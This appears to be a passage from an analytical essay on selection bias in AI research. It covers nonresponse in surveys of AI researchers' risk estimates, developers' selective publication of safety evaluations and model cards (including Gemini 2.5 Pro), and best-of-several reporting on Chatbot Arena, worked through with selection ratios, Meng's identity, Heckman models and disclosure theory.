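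Mercer and colleagues did not test multilevel regression with post-stratification. *The most important aspect of a statistical analysis* (2018), a reply to their report, argues that complex methods can make a large difference because they let analysts adjust for more variables. This is compatible with the finding, since the improvement would still come from the additional variables.

Weighting can also increase the error. Mercer (2017) cites an earlier study in which weighting increased the error in 12 of 17 online samples. This can happen when two biases partly cancel and the weights remove only one. In the ESPAI, correcting for women would slightly lower the estimated risk and correcting for Asia would raise it, so making only one of the corrections might move the estimate further from the truth.

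Later work agrees with these results but adds little detail. *Evaluating the Accuracy of Google Surveys* (January 2019) found that weighting reduced errors by 24% in Pew's surveys and by 10% in Google's. The Harris Poll's *Customizing Weighting Schemes for Online Opt In Samples* (2023) found that, after demographic weighting, the Harris online panel still differed from a Pew reference survey in volunteering and party affiliation.

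For a survey about AI risk, the equivalent of party affiliation would be some sign of a researcher's prior views. A survey team could check whether each person it invited had published on AI safety or signed a public letter about AI risk, because that information is available for both respondents and nonrespondents. This check would probably do more to settle the argument about the ESPAI than a better model of gender and citations.

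### When disclosure depends on the result

Weights correct only the selection that the chosen characteristics explain. The developer in the first section ran 40 biology and chemistry evaluations with 16 failures and 60 others with 4 failures. Suppose that in both areas it publishes 80% of its passes and 40% of its failures. On average, readers see a failure rate of 25% in biology and chemistry and 3.4% elsewhere. Weighting these by the true numbers of tests gives

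0.40 × 25% + 0.60 × 3.4% = 12%.

The unweighted figure was 11%, and the true rate is 20%. The weights correct for the shortage of biology and chemistry results, but within each area failures are still half as likely as passes to be published.

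## Testing how strong the selection would have to be

Weighting fails when an answer affects whether it is disclosed, because analysts cannot tell from the published answers how strong that effect is. They can still assume a strength, calculate the result it implies, and judge whether an effect that strong is believable.

### The selection ratio

Suppose a survey asks whether people give AI at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction or something similarly bad, and call those who do "concerned". Let *P* be the concerned share of everyone invited. Concerned people reply with probability *p*₁ and the others with probability *p*₂, so the replies contain the two groups in the proportion

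*P* × *p*₁ to (1 − *P*) × *p*₂

The odds of being concerned are the number of concerned people divided by the number of others. Among respondents, those odds equal the true odds, *P*/(1 − *P*), multiplied by *p*₁/*p*₂. That second factor is the selection ratio, so

true odds = observed odds / selection ratio

For the developer that published 8 failures and 64 passes, the published odds of failure are 8/64 = 0.125. It was half as likely to publish a failure as a pass, so the true odds are 0.125/0.5 = 0.25, which is a failure rate of 20%.

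In the 2023 ESPAI, between 38% and 51% of respondents were concerned, depending on the question. If we take 40% as a round figure, the observed odds of concern are 40/60, or about 0.67.

| Selection ratio | Concerned share of everyone invited | Response rate, concerned | Response rate, others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 18% | 33% | 11% |
| 2 | 25% | 24% | 12% |
| 1.5 | 31% | 19.5% | 13% |
| 1 | 40% | 15% | 15% |
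| 1/1.5 | 50% | 12% | 18% |

The formula does not include the overall response rate, but that rate limits how large the ratio can be, because no group can reply at a rate above 100%. If every concerned researcher had answered the ESPAI, the ratio would be 10.4 and the concerned share would be 6%, which is also the worst-case lower limit.

### The dispute over a 15% response rate

The commenter on AI Impacts' summary of the results who proposed $100 payments also argued more broadly that many AI researchers seem unconcerned about AI risk, so they may never have opened the survey, and that a 15% response rate cannot rule out serious bias. The commenter cited medical journals as a standard, saying that JAMA asks for response rates above 60% and the BMJ for more than 65%.

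A threshold like that gives some protection. With a 60% response rate and 40% of respondents concerned, the selection ratio could not exceed 2.1, and the true share could not be below 24%. With a 15% response rate, the ratio can be up to five times as large. The critic is therefore right that a low response rate cannot rule out a large ratio, but it is not evidence that the ratio is large.

Groves and Peytcheva's *The impact of nonresponse rates on nonresponse bias* (2008), the 59-study compilation mentioned in the first section, found very little correlation between response rates and bias. The National Research Council gives examples consistent with this. A Belgian health survey had a response rate of 61.4%, above the 60% threshold, but put the share of people in poor health 19% lower than a census that nearly everyone answered. The Pew Research Center ran one survey with a 25% response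 rate and a more thorough one with 50%, and 77 of 84 results were statistically indistinguishable. The other seven differed by 4 to 8 percentage points. An eight-point error on a share of around 40% corresponds to a selection ratio of about 1.4, although half the people sampled for Pew's more thorough survey still didn't respond.

Bias varies from question to question even within one survey, so none of this shows that the ESPAI is unbiased. It does undermine the use of a single response-rate cutoff. The US government has a more sensible rule, under which an agency that expects a response rate below 80% must analyse the bias but may still publish.

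Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, responded to the critic by asking how large the bias could be. He estimated that if concerned people were three times as likely to respond, correcting for this would cut the concerned share from 40% to about 20%, close to the 18% in the table. He thought so large an effect was implausible, because the invitation described a survey about progress in AI and views on risk could affect the decision to respond only indirectly. Even a twofold effect would have surprised him. The largest demographic differences in response were about 1.5-fold, which led him to expect a true share between 30% and 50%.

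Selection affects a survey's result less when it acts on opinion indirectly, through interest in the subject. Suppose that a fifth of researchers are interested in AI's long-term effects and are three times as likely as the others to reply. If 60% of the interested researchers are concerned, compared with 35% of the rest, the true share is 40% and the share among respondents is 46%. The selection ratio is only 1.26 for concern, compared with 3 for interest, because many interested researchers are unconcerned and many concerned ones are uninterested.

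However, Christiano's figure of 1.5 is probably too low. Grace and colleagues found that industry researchers were 61% as common among respondents as among nonrespondents. If industry researchers made up 20% to 40% of the nonrespondents, everyone else replied at 1.7 to 1.9 times their rate. Response rates in this survey therefore did differ nearly twofold between groups, although a busy job affects whether someone answers an email more directly than an opinion about extinction does.

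Katja Grace, who leads the ESPAI, relies mainly on the finding that the median estimate of extinction risk was still 5% among respondents who had thought little about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. AI Impacts argues that people who have barely considered a subject are unlikely to take a 15-minute survey because of that subject.

This is good evidence against the explanation that activists and safety researchers skewed the survey by replying in disproportionate numbers. Only 10.3% of respondents had given the subject "a great deal" of thought. Even if all of them were concerned and had been three times as likely to reply as anyone else, correcting for this would lower the concerned share only from 40% to 36%. The subgroup result is weaker evidence about the other nonrespondents. Among researchers who had thought little about AI risk, those who answered may still differ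 from those who deleted the email, perhaps because the latter found all talk of the future of AI tiresome.

AI Impacts has also looked for signs that people reply because they recognise the organisers. In 2022 Grace sent invitations with different combinations of logos, including those of Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is known for its warnings about AI. Response rates were 8% to 9% for every combination. She was trying to raise participation and changed other parts of the invitation at the same time, so she does not call this a careful experiment.

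The critic's belief that most researchers are unconcerned came from conversations with two computer science professors. The critic offered these conversations only as background to their scepticism, and Grace asked why they would be a less biased source than the survey. Christiano's impression of academic opinion matched the survey. Both impressions are weak evidence about nonrespondents.

Both sides could accept Christiano's further point that selection distorts comparisons over time less than it distorts the levels themselves. The share of respondents who gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance fell from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023. With a selection ratio of 2 in both years, the true shares would be 32% and 23%, but the odds would still fall by a third. This holds only if the ratio stayed the same, and it may not have, because far more people dropped out of the 2022 survey partway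 through.

### Meng's identity

The selection ratio suits yes-or-no questions. Meng's identity covers any kind of answer by using a correlation. It rewrites the first section's bias formula as

error = *ρ* × √((1 − *f*)/*f*) × *σ*

Here *ρ* is the correlation between replying and the answer, *f* is the share of the group that replied, and *σ* is the standard deviation of the answers across the whole group.

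For the ESPAI, *f* is 0.15, so √((1 − *f*)/*f*) is 2.38. The standard deviation for a 40% share is √(0.4 × 0.6), or 0.49. A correlation of 0.05, which most researchers would call negligible, gives an error of 0.05 × 2.38 × 0.49 = 0.058, or about 6 percentage points. This corresponds to a selection ratio of about 1.3.

A random sample would typically be off by this much if its size were

*f* / ((1 − *f*) × *ρ*²)

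which is about 70. On this assumption, the ESPAI's 2,778 replies are as informative about the share of concerned researchers as 70 random ones. With a selection ratio of 1.5 the correlation is about 0.08 and the number falls to 25. The comparison makes the survey look bad, but a random sample of 70 would still be enough to show that concern is common.

The ratio of Meng's error to the standard error of a random sample of the same size is approximately *ρ*√*N*, where *N* is the size of the whole group. For a given correlation, the error therefore grows relative to what the usual formulas predict as the population grows. The abstract of a talk by Meng calls this the Law of Large Populations (McGill University, 2018). With 18,459 working addresses and a correlation of 0.05, the ESPAI's error would be nearly seven times the conventional standard error.

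Bradley and colleagues checked vaccination surveys against official counts, so the same calculation can be done with a known error. The United States has about 255 million adults, and the Facebook survey collected about 250,000 responses a week, so *f* was roughly 0.001. A 17-point overestimate then requires a correlation of only about 0.01.

A correlation with a rare event, such as replying to the Facebook survey, is small even when selection is strong, so it would be a mistake to apply that 0.01 to the ESPAI and conclude that its error is about one point. Selection ratios are easier to compare between surveys. If true uptake was about 60%, the Facebook survey's figure of 77% means that vaccinated people were about 2.2 times as likely as others to end up in the results. The same ratio in the ESPAI would require a correlation of about 0.17. The Facebook survey shows that twofold selection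 effects do happen, but the randomly recruited Ipsos panel's error of about 4 points corresponds to a ratio of only about 1.2.

The ESPAI's recruitment falls between the two. The team wrote to named people, paid them and sent several reminders, but most did not respond. A ratio of 1.5 is easy to believe, and the Facebook survey makes 2 hard to dismiss. A ratio of 3 would need a stronger mechanism than anyone in the dispute has described.

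### Shifting the missing answers

A pattern-mixture model starts from the difference between the answers of respondents and nonrespondents, instead of their chances of replying. In its simplest form, the analyst assumes that nonrespondents' average differs from respondents' by an amount *δ*:

group mean = *m* + (1 − *r*) × *δ*

With a response rate of 15% and 40% of respondents concerned, the concerned share for everyone is 40 − 0.85 × 20 = 23% if the share is 20 points lower among nonrespondents than among respondents.

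This form is useful because *δ* can be calculated from a specific assumption about the nonrespondents. In 2024 the ESPAI team sent nonrespondents a link where they could explain why they had declined. Of the 12 people who used it, two mentioned wanting to prevent consequences they expected from such research, and AI Impacts treats this as a hint that perhaps 10% of nonrespondents declined because of their opinions. If all of those people were unconcerned and the other nonrespondents resembled respondents, *δ* would be −4 points and the overall share about 37%. If a quarter of nonrespondents had declined for this reason, under the same assumptions, the overall share would be about 32%. Twelve answers are far too few to establish either figure, but the calculation shows that a boycott would have to be very large to explain most of the reported concern.

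An analyst who can't settle on one value for *δ* can give it a probability distribution. Suppose the best guess is −5 points, with a standard deviation of 10. The estimate for everyone is then about 36%, with a 95% interval from 19% to 52%. Almost all of that width comes from doubt about the nonrespondents rather than from sampling error.

Tipping-point analysis reverses the procedure. The analyst states a conclusion and finds the weakest selection that would overturn it.

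| Claim about everyone invited | Respondents | Selection ratio at which it fails | Corresponding share of nonrespondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than half give a catastrophe at least a 5% chance | 58% | 1.4 | 49% |
| At least a quarter give it at least 10% | 40% | 2 | 22% |
| At least a tenth give it at least 10% | 40% | 6 | 5% |
| At least a twentieth give it at least 10% | 40% | None possible | – |

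The first claim means that the median is at least 5%, which is the survey's best-known result. It is also the easiest claim to overturn, since a ratio of 1.4 would be enough, and that is within the range Christiano considered ordinary. Grace's subgroup finding makes it less likely that more concerned researchers were overrepresented, and so does the lower response rate among researchers in Asia, whose median was higher. Even if the claim were overturned, the median would probably drop only to another small figure, such as 3%. A claim that could withstand a twofold effect is that about a quarter of researchers or more see at least a 10% chance.

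The mean also has a tipping point. On the most widely assigned extinction question, respondents' mean answer was 16.2%. The mean for everyone contacted would be below 10% only if nonrespondents averaged less than 8.9%, a little over half the respondents' mean.

### Heckman's selection model

The methods above require the analyst to choose the strength of selection. The economist James Heckman developed a model in the 1970s that tries to estimate it. One of the original problems was wages, which are on record only for people who have jobs. The model has two parts. A person

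replies if *γz* + *u* > 0

and would give the answer *βx* + *ε*.

The observed characteristics *z* affect replying and *x* affect opinion, while *γ* and *β* measure how much. The unobserved influences *u* and *ε* follow normal distributions and may be correlated. Among people who reply, the average answer is

*βx* + *c* × *λ*

The term *λ* is the height of the normal curve at the cutoff for replying, divided by the chance of replying. It rises as fewer people reply, from 1.40 when 20% do to 1.75 when 10% do. The analyst uses data on everyone invited to estimate each person's chance of replying, calculates *λ* for each respondent, and then fits the answers to *x* and *λ* together. The coefficient *c* on *λ* measures selection on opinion, and subtracting *c* × *λ* removes its effect.

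The final step is unreliable if the same characteristics predict both replying and opinion. The analyst calculates *λ* from those characteristics, and over much of its range it is nearly linear in them. If industry researchers reply less often and give lower answers, the analyst cannot tell from the regression whether industry researchers in general hold different views or whether an unusual minority of them replied. The analyst can separate the two explanations only by using the slight curve in *λ*. That curve depends on the assumption of normal distributions, which nobody can check for people who did not reply.

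The model therefore needs at least one variable that affects replying but not opinion. A randomly assigned payment is ideal. Suppose 10% of an unpaid group reply, with a mean risk of 18%, and 20% of a paid group reply, with a mean of 16%. The groups hold the same range of opinions, so the two-point gap must come from the difference in *λ*, which is 0.355. *c* is therefore 2/0.355, or 5.6 points, and the mean for everyone is 18 − 5.6 × 1.755, or about 8%. If the unpaid group had averaged 17% instead, the estimate would be 12%. A one-point change in one group changes the estimate by four points, so the groups have to be large.

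The ESPAI team has varied two things that might serve this purpose, the logos and a $50 offer. The logos are unsuitable because they did not noticeably change the response rate. The $50 offer did change it, but the team has not published the two pilot groups' answers. The Norwegian experiment described earlier suggests another problem. People who never saw the invitation and people who refused it differed from participants in opposite directions, but Heckman's model has only one *u* for both.

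A suitable variable is harder to find for safety evaluations. One that might work is whether a test finished before the model card's deadline, unless tests that find problems also take longer.

### Forty per cent or three per cent

A second large survey seems to contradict the ESPAI. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked researchers to name their single biggest worry about AI. About 3% named existential risk, which the paper presents as a corrective to the attention such risks receive.

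If the two results measured the same opinion in the same population, and selection in the ESPAI explained the whole gap, the selection ratio would have to be

(40/60) / (3/97) = 22.

That is impossible at a 15% response rate, which allows a ratio of at most 10.4. Selection would also have to work in the opposite direction in the other survey. If concerned researchers were three times as likely as others to answer the ESPAI, they would have to be about one-seventh as likely as others to answer O'Donovan's survey.

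Nonresponse is no less of a problem in the newer survey. O'Donovan and colleagues invited 99,516 authors of AI papers in the summer of 2024 and offered no payment. Their reported response rate of 7.6% matches the 7,595 people who started the survey. After dropping incomplete surveys and those without a ticked consent box, they analyzed 4,260 responses, or 4.3% of those invited. They acknowledge that some self-selection is likely.

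The wording of the question explains much more. A researcher who gives extinction a 10% chance may still worry most about fraud or unemployment, which are nearly certain to affect somebody. Answers were also spread across many categories, and even the most common worry, malicious use, appeared in only 10.6% of responses. O'Donovan and colleagues sorted worries related to existential risk into separate categories, including alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified safety fears (1.6%) and disempowerment (1.0%). Together with existential risk itself (3.4%), these cover at most 12% of responses, since one response could fall into several categories. At 12%, the ratio needed drops from 22 to about 5.

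Another pair of questions is closer in meaning. In O'Donovan's survey, 9% of researchers thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits. In the ESPAI, 68% thought good long-run outcomes from human-level AI were more likely than bad ones, so at most 32% thought the reverse. A selection ratio of at most 4.8 would explain that gap, though O'Donovan's question was about AI in general and the ESPAI's was about machines that can do every task better than people.

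The ESPAI respondents did not put extinction first either. When Grace and colleagues asked how much concern various scenarios deserved over the next 30 years, 86% chose "substantial" or "extreme" for the spread of false information. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with badly set goals was not among the five scenarios that drew the most concern. If O'Donovan's team had asked these respondents for a single worry, most would probably have named something other than extinction.

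Wording can have large effects even when the questions look alike. In the ESPAI, the concerned share ranged from 38% to 51% across four questions about catastrophe, even though random assignment meant that similar people answered each version. A selection ratio of 1.7 would produce a spread that large. An organiser could measure the effect of wording here by asking a random half of one sample for a probability and the other half for their greatest worry. Any selection would be the same in both halves, so the difference between them would come from the questions.

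## Reading what developers choose to publish

A developer deciding which evaluations to put in a model card has seen the scores, whereas someone who ignores a survey usually doesn't know how others answered. If the developer leaves out an evaluation, the omission is therefore evidence about the result. That evidence can be strong or nearly worthless, depending mainly on whether the test took place and how much the developer normally publishes.

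### Why silence should mean bad news

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each set out the classic argument about sellers who know the quality of their goods. It applies equally well to developers that know how their models performed.

Suppose many developers have each measured a failure rate, and the rates are spread evenly from 0% to 100%. Each developer may publish its rate or keep quiet, but it can't lie. If they all kept quiet, readers would assume 50% for each, so every developer with a rate below 50% would look better by publishing. The silent ones would then average 75%, so those between 50% and 75% would want to publish too. The average among those still silent would rise to 87.5%, and this would continue until only developers with the worst possible rate had no reason to publish. Readers who follow this reasoning treat silence as the worst result, so nearly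 every developer publishes even without a law requiring it.

The argument assumes that publishing costs nothing, that readers can trust what a developer publishes, and that they know the developer has a result. In 1985 Ronald Dye, an accounting researcher, showed that bad results can stay hidden without the last assumption. Readers can't tell a developer that is withholding a bad result from one that never ran the test.

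Let *q* be the share of developers that have a result, and *t* the highest failure rate that anyone publishes. The silent developers are a mixture. A share 1 − *q* of all developers have no result and would average 50%, while a share *q*(1 − *t*) are hiding rates between *t* and 100%. A developer with a rate of exactly *t* gains nothing by publishing or by hiding, so *t* must equal the average that readers assume for the whole silent group. Solving for *t* gives

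*t* = (1 − √(1 − *q*)) / *q*

| Developers with a result | Highest failure rate published, and average assumed for silent developers |
|---|---|
| 50% | 59% |
| 75% | 67% |
| 90% | 76% |
| 99% | 91% |
| 100% | 100% |

When three-quarters of developers have a result, those with failure rates above 67% don't publish. Half of the developers who publish nothing are then withholding a result, and the rest don't have one. Even if only 1% of developers have no result, those with failure rates above 91% still don't publish.

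### How sceptical readers are

Both arguments depend on readers working out what silence implies. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in a laboratory game in which a sender could reveal private information to a receiver or withhold it. Senders revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, contrary to the universal disclosure predicted by Grossman and Milgrom's argument. How much they withheld was closely related to how they expected receivers to act, and those expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about withheld information, at least when they got no repeated feedback.

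Developers benefit from hiding bad results when readers are too trusting. If readers in the example above always assumed 50% for a silent developer, every developer with a failure rate above 50% would stay silent, and readers would underestimate the silent group's rate by 25 points on average. People who read model cards rarely learn what an unpublished score was, so they get little feedback that might correct this mistake. They can also overestimate a silent developer's failure rate, because they often don't know whether the developer ran the test.

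### Putting a number on silence

Suppose that 30% of a developer's tests go badly, and that it publishes 90% of its good results and 30% of its bad ones. Out of 1,000 tests, 300 go badly and 210 of those results stay unpublished. Of the 700 that go well, 70 stay unpublished. The chance that an unpublished result is bad is therefore 210/280, or 75%.

Now suppose that the developer runs only half of the 1,000 tests and chooses them without regard to what they would show. The unreported tests then include the 500 it didn't run, of which 150 would have gone badly, and the 140 it ran but withheld, of which 105 did go badly. The chance that an unreported test went badly, or would have if run, is 255/640, or about 40%.

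In general, if the developer runs a test with probability *q* and publishes bad results with probability *p*₁ and good ones with probability *p*₂,

odds of a bad result after silence = prior odds × (1 − *qp*₁) / (1 − *qp*₂)

| Chance that the test took place | Unreported, bad | Unreported, good | Chance of a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 210 | 70 | 75% |
| 90% | 219 | 133 | 62% |
| 50% | 255 | 385 | 40% |
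| 2% | 298 | 687 | 30% |

It is therefore worth finding out whether the test took place before deciding what a missing result means. An outside evaluator's confirmation that it did justifies using the top row, and a firm promise to run it in the developer's safety framework might justify using the second.

The calculation changes if the developer avoids tests it expects its model to fail. If it runs 60% of the tests that would go well and 30% of those that would go badly, it still runs about half of all tests, but silence now raises the chance of a bad result to 46%.

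A missing result is also stronger evidence of failure when the developer usually publishes. The hypothetical developer in the first section published 72 of its 100 results, and 12 of the 28 it withheld, or 43%, were failures. The more secretive company had the same selection ratio but withheld 82 results, 18 of which, or 22%, were failures. That is barely above the 20% failure rate for all its tests, so readers can learn very little from one more missing score at such a company.

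### Other reasons for withholding

Developers withhold results to prevent misuse and keep tests useful, as well as to avoid embarrassment. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's guidance in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), recommends being as open as possible by default but accepts three reasons for withholding details. Datasets about weapons or cyberattacks may be dangerous in themselves. A description of how testers got round a model's safeguards would help people who wanted to do the same. Test questions also lose their value once they are public, because they may end up in the training data of later models.

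All three concern the contents of a test, and none would normally prevent a developer from publishing the score. The guidance suggests that evaluators who can't release a dataset should explain how they built and validated it, perhaps with invented examples. It also distinguishes between audiences, so governments and other trusted bodies can see material the public can't, and developers can see the detailed vulnerabilities they need to fix. So a developer that cites security should still be able to tell the public that it ran the test, which version of the model it tested, and roughly how the model did. If it won't, security is a weaker explanation for the gap.

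There are exceptions, since a score alone can sometimes reveal a hazardous capability. In that case, the bad result itself gives the developer an innocent reason to withhold the score.

Companies also withhold information about safety evaluations for commercial reasons. At the Seoul summit in 2024, they promised transparency about these evaluations except where it would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". The companies judge what is disproportionate, although they also promised to share more detailed information with their home governments. A report may also be missing because it is unfinished or because the company thinks the model doesn't need one. OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1 on the grounds that it was "not a frontier model", according to Fortune.

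Non-publication is weaker evidence of a bad result when some results are withheld for a reason that applies equally to good and bad ones. If a confidentiality rule blocks half of all results regardless of what they show, the developer in the example publishes 45% of its good results and 15% of its bad ones. The chance that an unpublished result is bad is then 40%, the same as if the developer had never run half the tests.

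### Blank entries and low scores

The database behind *Evaluation Cards* collects published results from many organisations. Its guide for policymakers seems to contradict the sceptical reading. In the guide, a blank means only "not reported", and the list of mistakes to avoid includes "treating a missing value as a low score".

Most blanks in the database are not evidence of a bad result, because nobody ran the tests. In the last row of the table above, which covers such cases, the chance of a bad result is 30% both before and after readers notice the blank.

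The sceptical reading, that an unpublished result is probably bad, is right when readers know that the developer ran the test and has had time to write it up, no other reason for withholding the result fits, and the developer publishes most of its good results. Even then, nobody should enter the missing result in the database as a low score. In the example, a quarter of the missing results are good, so the 75% chance of a bad result belongs in the analyst's estimate, with its assumptions beside it.

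The guide describes the absence of a result as "itself a finding" and states that it is not evidence of safety. Elsewhere it treats an undisclosed detail as a claim that the developer intentionally did not make. This goes too far for most undisclosed details, because many developers never considered making the claim.

### Findings by outside evaluators

Outside testing would weaken the developer's control over what readers see, but only if the testers are free to publish. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scores 12 companies' published safety policies, as of December 2025, against 65 criteria. None of the companies promises not to suppress outside evaluators' findings.

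This doesn't prove that any company has suppressed a finding, since the scores cover what companies have written down, and practice may be better or worse. The companies scored poorly on most other things too, with a median of 18% and a highest score of 34%, for Anthropic. But their poor scores on this point do affect how an analyst should interpret the lack of a report from an outside evaluator. If the evaluator can publish whatever it finds, the lack of a report probably means that the work is unfinished or never took place. If it needs the developer's permission, the developer decides whether the evaluator's results are published, just as it does with its own, so an analyst should use the same disclosure probabilities for both.

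### Gemini 2.5 Pro's missing model card

Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card. It had promised at the White House in 2023 to publish a report on each major model more powerful than the existing ones, including any dangerous-capability evaluations it could responsibly disclose. On 2 April, a spokesperson told Nolan and Kahn (*Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, 2025) that Google had tested the model before release and that more safety information was "forthcoming", but Google had still published none a week later.

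The spokesperson's statement ruled out one innocent explanation, that Google had no results. The main remaining explanations were bad results and unfinished paperwork. Google published its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) on 16 April, about three weeks after the launch. Gülen (2025), in *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin*, reports complaints that it lacked important safety details. The card promised a full technical report once the 2.5 models were generally available, and separate reports on dangerous capabilities, "including one coming soon". When Google updated the card on 9 May, the introduction no longer mentioned the separate reports.

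Google's technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), followed that summer. It claims "robust safety metrics" for the whole model family. Google's tests found that Gemini 2.5 Pro had not reached any of the company's critical capability levels, the thresholds at which a model could pose severe risks without extra safeguards. However, the model had passed an early-warning threshold for helping with cyberattacks. Readers were therefore wrong if they had taken the missing card to mean either that the model had failed outright or that there was nothing to report.

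This case shows that a delay matters even when the eventual results are tolerable, because people had been using the model for months before they could see that warning, but one case can't show whether 75% or 40% is the better figure for silence in general. Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025) describes the complaint that followed in August. Google, which had not answered Nolan and Kahn's question about government testing in April, replied that the UK's AI Security Institute and other outside testers had checked the model. This confirmed that the tests took place but didn't give their results, and by the reasoning above, the absence of results means most when they certainly exist.

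Google also told Fortune that it would publish a fuller safety report "once per model family". Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology pointed out that this might leave specialised versions, such as those for coding or cybersecurity, without results of their own.

### Reporting the best of several attempts

A published score can also mislead when the developer made several attempts and reported the best. Suppose a developer tests ten versions of a model that are equally good at resisting attacks and publishes the lowest attack-success rate (the share of attack prompts that get the model to do something it should refuse). Each measured rate differs from the true one by chance, and the published rate is the one with the error most favorable to the developer.

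If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the best-scoring of *k* equally good candidates will on average look better than it is by a number of standard errors that depends only on *k*. That number is the average of the largest of *k* independent draws from a standard normal distribution, which is about 1.54 for *k* = 10.

Suppose the published rate is 15%, measured on 200 prompts. The standard error is √(0.15 × 0.85 / 200), or 2.5 percentage points. Picking the best of ten candidates lowers the published rate by an expected 1.54 × 2.5 = 3.9 points, so a better estimate of the true rate is about 19%. Readers seldom know how many candidates the developer tried, but they can repeat the calculation for several possible numbers.

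| Candidates tested | Expected advantage, in standard errors | Corrected attack-success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 15.0% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 16.4% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 17.9% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 18.9% |
| 50 | 2.25 | 20.7% |

The correction grows slowly with the number of candidates, so a rough guess at that number is enough. Going from ten candidates to fifty adds less than two points to the correction.

The correction is smaller when the versions' errors are correlated. If the developer tests all ten versions on the same 200 prompts and these happen to be easy to resist, every version looks better than it should. This shared error doesn't affect which version scores best, so only the rest of each error contributes to the expected advantage. When the errors have a correlation of *ρ*, the expected advantage is multiplied by √(1 − *ρ*). A correlation of 0.5 reduces the advantage from 1.54 standard errors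 to 1.09, and the correction from 3.9 points to 2.7.

In practice, candidate versions usually differ in quality, so choosing the one with the lowest measured rate is partly a real improvement. If the true rates vary as much as the measurement errors do, the lowest of ten measured rates will be about 5.4 points below the average true rate. On average, half of that gap is real and half is luck, so the published figure is about 2.7 points too low.

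Unlike the selection bias in the first section, this error shrinks as the test gets longer. With 2,000 prompts, the correction for ten candidates would be only 1.2 points. The developer can remove the error by testing the chosen version again on new prompts and publishing only the second score.

The same arithmetic shows when luck can't explain a discrepancy. *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia et al., 2026) cites a case in which Google reported 71.8% for a Gemini model on MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark, while independent researchers reported 65.2%. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so the standard error is around 0.4 points, and picking the best of ten identical attempts would add only about 0.6 points. The 6.6-point gap must come mostly from something else, such as different prompts or model versions.

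### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

The best-documented case of private attempts comes from Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that ranks models by how much people like their answers. A user types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method, turns the votes into scores that account for the strength of each opponent. The leaderboard doesn't measure safety, but outsiders could partly observe its private tests, which is rarely possible with safety evaluations.

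*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) combined data on about 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. The team also collected about 5,800 contests from the site between January and March 2025 to trace anonymous models to their developers. Meta had tested 27 private versions before releasing its Llama 4 models, and Google had tested 10. Meta had another 16 on a separate leaderboard for image tasks. Developers did not have to publish the scores of versions they chose not to release. The team found no private models from academic labs. Many of its members disclosed that they worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

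The paper uses a simulation to show that a developer with a weaker family of models could outrank a stronger rival by testing many versions and publishing the best. The size of the gain is less clear, because the paper gives about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another. If the versions' scores follow a normal curve, the first figure implies a standard deviation of about 65 points and the second about 27, so the two figures can't describe the same set of models.

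The team also ran a real test by submitting the same Cohere model twice under different names. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the identical copies' confidence intervals overlap, which is true. Each score has a margin of error of about 21 points, or a standard error of nearly 11, so chance alone would produce a gap of at least 17 points about a quarter of the time. But Singh and colleagues' argument doesn't depend on the gap being unusual, because a developer that publishes the better of two such scores gains about 6 points on average. If it published the best score from 27 identical copies, it would gain about 21.

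LMArena calculates a smaller benefit, about 11 points after 50 private tests with 3,000 votes each. This is plausible if the versions are equally good, since 3,000 votes between well-matched models give a standard error of roughly 6 points, for which the formula gives a benefit of about 14. LMArena also says that the simulation's much larger gains depend on a spread the researchers chose arbitrarily, and that new votes after release soon remove the effect of luck.

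Most of the disagreement is about versions that really differ. LMArena regards finding the best one as a service to developers and users, and says that any developer may test as many as LMArena's system can handle. It reports that it helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in early 2025. New votes will eventually give an accurate score for whichever version a developer releases, but comparing developers will still be unfair if one chose from 27 versions and another submitted only one, and readers still won't know how the other 26 did. Willison made a similar objection to LMArena's first response, in which LMArena stressed that it publishes scores only for released models but did not address the hidden ones.

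Private testing can also help a developer improve its next model. Singh and colleagues found that their share of the prompts rose from 5.9% with one version on the site to 19.4% with three. When they trained a model on data that was 70% from Arena, its win rate on ArenaHard, a related benchmark, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses an AI judge, so the result may not carry over to human voters.

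LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the version of Llama 4 on the leaderboard was customised to appeal to human voters (quoted in Willison, 2025). Users could therefore learn little from its score about the version they could download.

Singh and colleagues most wanted the leaderboard to publish every private score permanently and to cap the number of private versions, perhaps at three per developer. LMArena has since changed its rules, but it did not make those changes. Its policy, adopted by September 2025, explicitly allows developers to test several versions and labels a privately tested model's score "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive after release. The company, now called Arena, also added a rule for models that appear on the leaderboard shortly before their public release. Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, updated in April 2026, the developer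 must confirm in writing that the listed and released versions are identical, and Arena removes the model if they differ. Arena also keeps a public list of retired models, as Singh and colleagues had requested.

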